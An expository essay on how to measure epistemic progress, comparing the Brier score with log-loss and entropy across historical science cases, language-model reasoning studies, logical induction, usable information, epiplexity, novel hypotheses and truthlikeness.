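Accuracy-first epistemology is the view that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value in beliefs. Its proponents most often measure accuracy with the Brier score. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) argues against this view using cases from the history of science.

Their main case is the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887. Physicists then believed that light travelled through an ether, and disagreed about whether the Earth moved through it or dragged it along. The experiment found no sign that the Earth moved through the ether, which counted against a stationary ether. There is no ether, but the result could not distinguish that possibility from a dragged ether.

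Lewis and colleagues imagine a well-informed physicist who starts with a probability of 0.04 for no ether, 0.48 for a dragged ether and 0.48 for a stationary one. The experiment eliminates the stationary ether and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, so the probabilities become 0.08, 0.92 and 0. The Brier score gets worse, rising from 1.38 to 1.69. The penalty for the dragged ether grows from 0.23 to 0.85, which outweighs the reductions for the other two hypotheses.

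The physicist has made progress as measured by log-loss. The experiment divides the probability of each surviving hypothesis by 0.52, so the log-loss on the truth falls by log₂(1/0.52), or 0.943 bits. The entropy falls by 0.811 bits, from 1.202 to 0.391, mainly because the physicist is now 92% sure of a false hypothesis. If the experiment had somehow moved all of the freed probability to the true hypothesis, the log-loss would have fallen by 3.70 bits, but the entropy would have fallen by only 0.203 bits.

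The table adds four more of their cases, each with the true hypothesis first and the eliminated one last. The Brier scores are theirs, and the last two columns are in bits.

| Experiment | Before | After | Brier score | Entropy drop | Log-score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey on the liver | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.67 to 0.50 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Michelson–Morley | 0.04, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.08, 0.92, 0 | 1.38 to 1.69 | 0.811 | 0.943 |
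| Foucault on light | 0.04, 0.76, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.95, 0 | 1.54 to 1.81 | 0.665 | 0.322 |
| Semmelweis on childbed fever | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.95, 0 | 1.66 to 1.81 | 0.493 | 2.322 |
| Vaccines and autism | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.47, 0.53, 0 | 0.555 to 0.562 | 0.236 | 0.074 |

Harvey showed that the liver does not continuously produce blood, but his work did not help to decide between the other two hypotheses about its function. Foucault's measurements supported Huygens's wave theory of light over Newton's particle theory, but light is made of photons. Semmelweis ruled out bad air as the cause of childbed fever, but he blamed particles from corpses instead of microbes.

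In the autism case, studies ruled out the MMR vaccine as a cause, but scientists remained unsure whether there were other environmental causes. The Brier score got worse even though the false hypothesis ended with a probability of just 0.53, so the score can get worse without scientists becoming nearly certain of something false.

In all these cases, the log-score gain is −log(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of the eliminated hypothesis. The gain is the same whichever surviving hypothesis is true, so it also equals the belief change. A scientist can therefore calculate the exact improvement in log-loss without knowing the truth when evidence only eliminates false hypotheses. The entropy drop is not a reliable guide to this improvement, since it is twice the log-score gain for Foucault's experiment and about a fifth of it for Semmelweis's.

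### Replies from accuracy-first philosophers

One reply is that the physicist had bad luck. Updating on the experiment had the best expected Brier score, but an update that is expected to improve the score can still make it worse, as when a faulty machine tests negative. Lewis and colleagues accept the theorem but find this description of the experiment absurd. They contrast the experiment with one from 1748, in which Needham and Buffon boiled gravy in sealed containers and later saw tiny things moving in it. The two men had probably seen dead bacteria jostled by Brownian motion, but the observation supported the false theory that life arises spontaneously. That evidence was misleading, whereas the Michelson–Morley result eliminated a false hypothesis and made the true one more probable.

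In another reply, *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn defends the Brier score's preference for an even spread of probability over the false answers, suggesting that such a spread may be better. Eliminating a hypothesis makes the spread less even, and this could outweigh the benefit of eliminating it. Lewis and colleagues do not reject the idea that an even spread has some value, but they object that the Brier score gives it too much weight.

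In an earlier paper, *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis imagine an inquirer who considers each false hypothesis three times as probable as the true one and eliminates the false ones one by one. With n false hypotheses left, the Brier score is 9n(n + 1)/(3n + 1)². It rises from 1.03 with ten left to 1.125 with one left, then falls to zero when the last one is eliminated. The log-loss is log₂(3n + 1), which falls at every step, from 4.95 bits with ten left to 2 with one left and then 0.

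Lewis and Fallis propose a rule called Elimination, by which ruling out a false hypothesis, while keeping the ratios between the other hypotheses' probabilities the same, should always improve accuracy. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park agrees that evidence favouring the truth over every falsehood seems to improve our beliefs, but argues that Lewis and Fallis draw hasty conclusions from their formal versions of this idea.

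Log-loss satisfies Elimination, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. This is because it is local, not just because it is logarithmic. A symmetric version of the score, which also adds −log₂(1 − p) for each false hypothesis with probability p, violates Elimination in the Michelson–Morley case. The score rises from 6.53 to 7.40 bits because it now heavily penalizes the physicist's belief in the dragged ether.

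Accuracy-first philosophers have a reason to prefer the symmetric version. They want to show that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could be more accurate whatever the truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* notes that the one-sided logarithm does not support this argument, because someone who was certain of every hypothesis at once would always have a log-loss of zero. Lewis and Fallis found that no measure then in use both satisfied Elimination and supported the argument.

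This is a serious problem for someone who wants to derive the laws of probability from accuracy alone, but it matters less to a statistician who assumes those laws and wants to score forecasts that obey them. For scoring such forecasts, the elimination cases are a reason to prefer log-loss.

They do not settle the matter against the Brier score, though. Suppose that a laboratory will build an instrument to study the dragged ether if that hypothesis becomes more probable than not. The Michelson–Morley result would lead it to waste money on the instrument, even though the result made the true hypothesis more probable. The Brier score takes such errors into account, whereas log-loss depends only on the probability of the true hypothesis. Whether the physicist's beliefs improved overall depends on how much these errors matter.

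Some accuracy-first philosophers would also give credit for moving to a false hypothesis that is closer to the truth. Semmelweis would get this credit because he was right that doctors' hands spread the disease, but Foucault would not, because waves are no closer to photons than Newton's particles are.

### Falling entropy in language models

The difference between certainty and accuracy matters in practice for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers track the entropy of a model's answer as it reasons. Some stop the model when the entropy stops falling, and others use falling entropy to predict that the answer will be right. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues asked when these uses of entropy are justified in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026).

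The entropy of the model's answer would tend to fall even if the reasoning were worthless, because the text written so far carries information about what the model will eventually answer. But that answer may be wrong. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 12 or 15, and a faulty step raises the probability of 12 to 0.9. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. If the correct answer is 15, the log-loss rises from 1 bit to 3.32 bits.

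Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore add an assumption, which gives their paper its title. Among the steps that lower the entropy of the answer, the log-score of the correct answer must rise on average. They measured whether the entropy and the log-loss on the correct answer rose and fell together during each piece of reasoning. They did not test the assumption directly, because estimating the average gain at every step would have taken too much computing.

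The researchers paused the model at regular points and had it finish the problem sixteen times from each point. They estimated the entropy from the spread of the answers and the log-loss from the share that were correct, then calculated the correlation between the two. A positive correlation means that the model tends to become more certain as it gets closer to the right answer, and a negative correlation means that it tends to become more certain as it gets further away.

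They tested sixteen open-weight models on four sets of problems: GSM8K and SVAMP (school arithmetic), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra part of MATH (competition problems). Some were base models, trained only to predict text. Others had post-training, which is further training on examples of good responses or with rewards for correct ones. The table gives the average correlations for six models they tested in both forms.

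| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, post-trained | MATH, base | MATH, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Post-training raised the correlation for all six models on both sets of problems, except for LLaMA-3.2-3B on SVAMP, where it fell from 0.42 to 0.40. The effect was large for the Gemma and LLaMA models, which became more certain of wrong answers on GSM8K before post-training. The Qwen models already had high correlations as base models, so post-training of this kind is not always necessary.

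A comparison of finished models cannot rule out other differences between them, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also trained the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to GSM8K problems and measured the correlation every 25 training steps. It began below zero, rose steadily and stayed positive. Their explanation is that a line of reasoning in ordinary text may lead to a right or a wrong answer, and a model learns to predict either. In worked solutions, the reasoning leads to the correct answer.

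The order of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Shuffling the words and symbols in each partial solution lowered the correlation for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K from 0.68 to −0.13.

The results were worst on MATH, where the average correlation was negative for nine of the sixteen models. A version of DeepSeek-R1 built for reasoning had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues suggest that the correlation fails when problems are too hard for the model, and the larger post-trained models did keep clearly positive correlations. But the researchers also cut off every solution at 600 tokens and counted unreadable answers as a separate category. Reasoning models often write much more than that on competition problems, so some of the apparent certainty may have come from solutions that were consistently cut off before reaching an answer.

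The models had between 1.5 and 34 billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so we can infer little from the correlations about how those systems behave. With stronger models too, anyone who uses falling entropy as a sign of correctness first has to check it on problems with known answers, and the result may not hold for harder problems.

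## Deduction, new hypotheses and nearness to the truth

In the cases so far, someone made an observation, the list of possible answers stayed fixed, and all wrong answers counted as equally wrong. The standard measure works badly when people learn by deducing consequences of what they already know, by thinking of possibilities they had missed, or by getting closer to a truth they have not reached.

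### What a calculation teaches

Suppose someone doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of π and gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10, for a log-loss of 3.32 bits. They then run a program that computes the digit, and their loss falls to zero. The information gain is zero despite this drop, because the digit follows from the definition of π and an ideal Bayesian would have been certain of it from the start.

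*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives this from the laws of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. In standard logic, any statement implies any true mathematical statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

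The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the general problem the scandal of deduction. If a valid argument never adds information to its premises, it is hard to say what mathematicians gain from proofs. Hintikka responded by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information gives no probability to contradictory possibilities, so no proof can increase it. Surface information leaves some probability on possibilities whose contradictions are still hidden, and a proof can increase it by exposing them. The distinction does not help with propositional logic. Even surface information never rises there, although checking whether a long formula is consistent can take an enormous amount of work.

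A defender of the standard measure can accept that deduction yields zero information gain, because the measure tracks what evidence adds and a calculation supplies no new evidence. But much of the measure's appeal came from the theorem that H(X|Y) is the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve. Only a forecaster who can calculate the posterior can achieve that loss, and people and computers often can't calculate it.

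### Probabilities for unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues deal with the problem by allowing a reasoner to be uncertain about mathematics. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Roughly, the reasoner meets their criterion for good reasoning if no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited amount. A strategy is feasible if a computer can generate it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

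Suppose a share pays $1 if the next digit of π is a 7. If a reasoner kept pricing these shares at 30 cents, a trader could sell one for every digit and make about 20 cents per share on average. The price for late digits must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers a program that quickly lists theorems without proving them. The reasoner learns to give each new theorem a probability close to 1, often long before a proof is available, much as G. H. Hardy could learn to trust the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs.

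With probabilities of this kind, calculating the digit of π gains 3.32 bits of log score, and proving that the digit is odd would gain 1 bit. However, the reasoner fully obeys the laws of probability only in the limit of infinite thinking time. At any finite time, the probabilities on a list of answers may add up to more than 1, and Gibbs' inequality then fails. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner learns to respect many logical patterns in a timely manner, but they have only poor bounds on how long this takes. They also acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and does not select what to think about, so it cannot help a mathematician choose the most informative calculation.

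### Information for a limited observer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, keep the ordinary laws of probability and limit the forecaster instead. They start with a family V of forecasting rules that an observer is able to use. The observer's residual entropy, H_V(X|Y), is the lowest expected log-loss of any rule in V. The usable information in Y is then

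H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's information gain.

Suppose the fault tester encodes its result as two digits. It sends 00 or 11 with equal probability for a negative, and 01 or 10 with equal probability for a positive. An engineer who compares the two digits recovers the result and gains 0.358 bits. An observer whose forecasts can depend on only one symbol can do no better than report the prior, because each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the result. If a clerk replaces each pair with the single symbol S for "same" or D for "different", the observer's usable information rises from zero to 0.358 bits.

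The clerk has only processed the message, so the increase in usable information violates the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting an intercepted message, which adds no Shannon information but makes the sender's plans much easier to predict. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes this as a violation. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that it is one, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the Shannon information stays at 0.358 bits while the amount the observer can use changes.

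Usable information isn't symmetric either. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be very hard. For an observer with limited time, the primes therefore give more usable information about the product than the product gives about them. The average gain is still never negative, as long as the observer can ignore the evidence, but the gain in a single case can be negative, as it can with the log score.

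The amount of usable information depends heavily on the choice of V. Xu and colleagues show that if an observer can report only normal distributions with a fixed spread, the entropy becomes the variance, apart from constants. Usable information therefore describes the observer as much as the evidence. This is a difference of degree, since information gain already depended on a prior, but we now have to specify what the observer can compute as well as what they believe.

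### Structure and apparent randomness

Usable information ignores how complicated a forecasting rule is. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this into account. For a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider every program that can calculate probabilities for X within T. They then choose the program with the lowest total of

length of the program in bits + expected log-loss on X

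The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", which is meant to measure the structure that the observer can learn. The program's expected log-loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

A pseudorandom generator shows the difference. It is a fixed calculation that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 100-bit seed produces a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 100 bits. But for an observer who cannot search through all the seeds, the time-bounded entropy, which measures apparent randomness, is close to a million bits. The epiplexity, which measures structure, is tiny because the best available program treats every bit as a coin toss.

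Other calculations create both entropy and epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, where each cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours'. Rule 15 produced a periodic pattern that the models learned quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both small. The models could not predict the results of rule 30, which had high entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly as the models found more patterns, so epiplexity was high.

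A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to add up how far the loss on each symbol exceeds its final level during training. If a model's loss is 3, 2 and 1.5 bits on the first three symbols and 1 bit on each one after that, the estimate is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 bits.

The chain rule fails for time-bounded entropy. Shannon's total is the same whether a forecaster predicts X or Y first, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded totals can differ, assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They also trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity, perhaps because the models had to learn more about how positions arise. With little computing power, the order made no difference.

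This work explains how a calculation can produce something worth learning, but epiplexity describes a whole source of data and does not measure what is learned from one proof. For a single theorem, the log-score gain is a more direct measure. Finzi and colleagues also note that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

### Hypotheses that nobody had considered

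An engineer investigating a breakdown gives a probability of 0.75 that the motor is the cause and 0.25 that the pump is. The entropy is 0.811 bits. A colleague then suggests a loose cable. The engineer gives this a probability of 0.2 and keeps the motor three times as probable as the pump, so the motor falls to 0.6 and the pump to 0.2. The entropy rises to 1.371 bits, even though the colleague may have named the actual cause.

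Belief change, the better measure for a surprising test result, does not work here because the engineer had no earlier probability for the cable. If we treat the missing probability as zero, the belief change is infinite, however little probability the engineer now gives the cable. Lukits (2021), in *Symmetry and partial belief geometry*, makes this point about a change from probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. That change would take infinite information, and standard updating cannot produce it. The reverse is an ordinary update, with a belief change of 0.737 bits.

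The log-score gain is more instructive. If the cable is loose, the engineer's log-loss falls from infinity to 2.32 bits. If the motor or the pump has failed, the loss rises by log₂(1/0.8), or 0.322 bits. Taking a new suggestion seriously therefore adds little to the loss if the suggestion is mistaken, and can prevent an infinite loss if it is correct.

One way to avoid the infinity is to include "something else" on the list from the start. An engineer who began with 0.6 for the motor, 0.2 for the pump and 0.2 for something else could later divide the last figure into 0.15 for a loose cable and 0.05 for causes still unknown. The entropy rises from 1.371 to 1.533 bits because the list is longer, but the probabilities of the original three answers stay the same. The belief change measured on those three answers is therefore zero, and the colleague's idea gets no credit. The probability of "something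 else" is also hard to update, because nobody knows how probable a test result would be under causes that nobody has described.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for lists that lack such an entry. A new answer may take probability from the old ones, but the ratios between the old ones should stay the same. If the engineer later rules out the cable, Bayes' rule restores the original 0.75 and 0.25.

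An example from Lukits shows that KL divergence also favours keeping ratios. Sherlock Holmes suspects Mr R with probability 1/3, Ms S with 1/2 and Ms T with 1/6. Evidence then raises his probability that the culprit is a man to 1/2. The smallest change that fits this evidence, as measured by KL divergence, gives Ms S 3/8 and Ms T 1/8, which keeps their ratio at three to one. The squared distance behind the Brier score would give them 5/12 and 1/12. Keeping ratios also means the result doesn't change if Holmes splits one suspect's entry by an irrelevant fact, such as whether the pound rose against gold.

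But a new idea can justify changing the ratios between the probabilities of old hypotheses. Suppose an engineer thinks a motor fault and a pump fault are equally probable, then realises that the pump could fail in two separate ways, each as probable as a motor fault. The odds of a motor fault to a pump fault should then move from 1:1 to 1:2. Reverse Bayesianism therefore works better when the new idea is a rival to the old hypotheses than when it is an insight into one of them.

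Another approach is to give the new hypothesis the prior it would have had if someone had thought of it earlier. Suppose the engineer's records show a pattern of stoppages that has probability 0.1 if either the motor or the pump is at fault, but 0.8 if a cable is loose. With a prior of 0.05 for the cable, the pattern has an overall probability of 0.135, and the cable's posterior is 0.296. Adding the cable to the list of hypotheses lowers the log-loss on the records from 3.32 to 2.89 bits, so the new hypothesis gets 0.433 bits of credit for explaining the evidence. But the engineer chose the prior of 0.05 after seeing the records, and it is easy to set a prior too high in hindsight.

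The choice matters in real cases such as the Michelson–Morley example, where the log-score gain of 0.943 bits depends on the assumption that a physicist in 1887 gave some probability to there being no ether. Lewis and colleagues consider the objection that no such hypothesis existed yet. They reply that a scientist could have understood the idea that light somehow travels through a vacuum, and would have given it a low probability. If the physicist had never considered it, there would be no prior from which to calculate the gain.

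In principle, a reasoner could include every hypothesis from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues describe Ray Solomonoff's method, which gives some prior probability to every computable sequence of observations. No computable theory could be new to a reasoner who used this method, but no computer can carry it out. For anyone with limited time, thinking of a hypothesis is therefore partly a problem of calculation, like finding a digit of π.

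### A wider complaint about KL divergence

Lukits objects to information theory as an account of belief, even when the list of answers is fixed. He prefers it to the geometry behind the Brier score, but argues that KL divergence behaves too strangely to describe how far apart two states of belief are.

Lukits first objects that moving from one set of probabilities to another in two steps gives a smaller total change than moving directly, just as two positive fault tests produce a smaller total belief change one at a time than together. He proves that this happens whenever the intermediate probabilities lie on the straight line between the two sets.

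The other complaint concerns the difference between going and returning. Lukits compares it to cycling between towns at different altitudes. If it is harder to cycle from A to B than back, and harder from B to C than back, it should also be harder from A to C than back. He gives three sets of probabilities that break this rule:

| Change | Belief change | Belief change in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to B (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.070 | 0.063 |
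| B (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to C (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| A (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to C (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.072 | 0.078 |

Frankel and Kamenica proved that no true distance gives the same expected total whichever evidence comes first, which is a good answer to the first complaint. Lukits himself warns against holding divergences to the rules for distances.

The cycling example is harder to explain if belief change is supposed to measure the effort of changing one's mind than if it is the loss that an update saves, judged by the new probabilities. In the second case, the two directions use different probabilities to judge the forecasts, so there is no reason to expect them to behave like the two directions on a hill. Lukits proposes describing beliefs with differential geometry, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but he leaves that theory for later work.

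### Near misses

A jar holds 200 screws. Two people guess the number, and each gives a probability of 0.1 to 200. The first puts the remaining 0.9 on 201, and the second puts it on 300. Their forecasts have the same log-loss (3.32 bits), entropy (0.469 bits) and Brier score, although the first person is clearly closer to the truth.

Philosophers call this kind of closeness truthlikeness or verisimilitude. Karl Popper tried to define it because he wanted to explain how science could progress through a series of false theories. He counted one theory as closer to the truth than another if it had more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without fewer true ones. Oddie recounts in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* how this definition failed. Adding a truth to a false theory always adds falsehoods, and removing a falsehood always removes truths, so by Popper's definition no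 false theory is closer to the truth than any other.

A similar difficulty affects probabilities. Kepler thought the Earth's orbit was an ellipse and Copernicus thought it was a circle. Both were wrong, because the Moon and the other planets disturb the orbit, but Kepler was closer. The philosopher James Joyce suggested that Kepler's beliefs would have a better total score because Kepler would also believe many more truths, such as that the Earth's average distance from the Sun varies with the season. Oddie replied that if we count every statement that can be formed from a list of answers, any two people who are certain of different false answers are right about equally many. For example, since there are eight planets, someone who thinks there are seven is right that there are at least six, and someone who thinks there is one is right that there are either one or eight.

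Oddie then proves that a large class of strictly proper scores conflicts with a principle he calls Proximity. Suppose the question is whether tomorrow will be hot and whether it will be rainy, and it turns out to be both. One person was certain of "hot and dry", which is half right. Another spread their belief evenly over the three wrong answers, including "cold and dry". Proximity implies that the first person is at least as accurate as the second. But the second person has the lower average squared error over all the statements that can be formed from the four answers, 0.36 compared with 0.53.

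The theorem assumes that penalties have an upper limit, so it does not cover log-loss. This exception does little to defend log-loss, which ignores distance and gives both people an infinite penalty.

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, argues that Proximity is too strong. Suppose there are three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another gives a probability of 0.5 each to two and four. Both people place all their belief exactly one planet from the truth, but Proximity rules out preferring the second person's beliefs. Schoenfield thinks that someone who cares about nearness to the truth may also care about how evenly belief is spread over falsehoods, since people who spread it evenly lose less on average when they face bets at unknown odds. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, also defends a unified account of truthlikeness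 and accuracy against Oddie.

### Scores that respect distance

Schoenfield's solution is to score the answers to "are there at most 199?", "are there at most 200?" and so on, and add up the penalties, instead of scoring the exact number of screws. The forecaster who favours 201 then gets only one question badly wrong, while the one who favours 300 gets a hundred badly wrong. If the penalties are squared errors, meteorologists call this total the ranked probability score. The same construction works with log-loss.

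In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, McCutcheon gives a score that works with any measure of distance between answers, even if the answers have no natural order. He merges each pair of answers in turn, calculates the log-loss on the shorter list, and adds up the results, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. A forecaster who favours a near miss does well when the merged pair contains both the near miss and the truth. The last row of the table shows this score for the numbers 200, 201 and 300, with weights of 1/(1 + distance).

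| Score | 0.9 on 201 | 0.9 on 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss on the exact number | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Brier score on the exact number | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Squared errors on "at most" questions | 0.81 | 81 |
| Log-loss on "at most" questions | 3.32 | 332 |
| McCutcheon's score | 0.07 | 1.69 |

McCutcheon's score is strictly proper whenever there are at least three answers, and so is the total log-loss on the "at most" questions. Both are sums of ordinary log-losses (weighted, in McCutcheon's case), so the expected gain is a sum of ordinary information gains, with the same weights. A score can therefore take distance into account and still use the logarithm. But the total is no longer the information gained about a single question, because it counts overlapping uncertainties several times. It also isn't local, and locality was part of the justification for using log-loss on the exact number.

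These scores do not always reward moving belief closer to the truth. Suppose again that there are three planets, and a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.91, 0.01, 0, 0.03 and 0.05 to the numbers from one to five. Moving 0.04 of probability from five planets to two brings that 0.04 closer to the truth, but raises the total squared error on the "at most" questions from 1.68 to 1.75. The forecaster was already far too confident that there were at most two planets, and the move increases that confidence. Schoenfield gives a similar example, and proves that moves on the same side of the truth do not have this problem.

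Using absolute errors instead of squared ones would solve this problem, but that score is not proper. Suppose a person's evidence supports a probability of 0.9 for eight planets and 0.1 for one, and rules out every other number. The person could lower their expected absolute error from 1.26 to 0.78 by moving the 0.1 from one planet to seven, even though they are sure that there aren't seven. With squared errors, the same move raises the expected penalty from 0.63 to 0.69.

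None of these constructions can settle which distance to use. Schoenfield gives the example of a host wondering how many guests will come to a party. If the host is deciding how many chairs to set out, fifteen guests is closer to fourteen than to thirteen. If the host is planning a game for pairs, fifteen is more like thirteen, because both leave someone without a partner. A defender of entropy can fairly say that distance belongs in the choice of question, or in the payoffs when there is a decision to make. But the objection still holds against treating the entropy of the exact answer as a complete account of how much someone has learned.

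### Can bits measure understanding?

Suppose two apprentices are certain that a machine is faulty. One read it on a label, and the other knows that a worn bearing is overheating the motor. Both have a log-loss of zero on whether the machine is faulty, but only the second seems to understand what is wrong.

Someone who wants to measure understanding in bits can again add questions. If there are eight possible repairs, and the first apprentice thinks each is equally likely to be the one that works, that apprentice has 3 bits of uncertainty about the repair, while the second has none. On this view, understanding a machine means giving accurate answers to many questions about it, including what would happen if someone changed a part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accuracy-first philosophers must hold that any other virtue of a credence derives from its accuracy, so this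 view suits them. Lewis and colleagues note that different accounts of scientific progress describe it as growth in knowledge, understanding or truthlikeness.

One objection is that the first apprentice could memorise all the answers. A table of 1,000 answers and a short rule that generates them can have the same log-loss. Counting the length of the description, as Finzi and colleagues do, would distinguish them, but a shorter description does not always mean better understanding. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine how patterns on a grid develop. On a fast enough computer, a short program can predict the grid by applying the rules repeatedly. An observer with less time has to learn about the objects that appear, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. That takes a longer program and gives less exact predictions, yet many people would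 say this observer understands the game better.

Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, raises a different objection, that a lesson conveys nothing to someone who lacks the background to follow it. In her model, a learner starts with some concepts and can learn each new one only after its prerequisites. A child who doesn't know addition gets nothing from a lesson that explains multiplication as repeated addition. This makes the returns to teaching uneven. Suppose two trainees each need three lessons in sequence to do a job, but there is time for only four lessons in total. Giving two lessons to each leaves both unable to do the job, while giving three to one trainee produces one competent worker.

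Taşkesen concludes that understanding is more than accumulated information. But her model still uses Shannon's measure for part of the problem, since the learner must also work out which concept the teacher has in mind. Information gain also already allows one observation to make another useful, as when the first of two coins reveals nothing about whether they match until someone sees the second. The model also uses "understanding" in a narrow sense, since a concept can be a misconception and a learner can therefore "understand" something false.

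If the two apprentices gave the same probabilities on every question about the machine, including how to explain the fault and where else it might occur, it would be hard to say what the second still understood better. But nobody can list all those questions in advance. People often show understanding by answering a question no one had anticipated, and the bits gained depend on which questions were listed.
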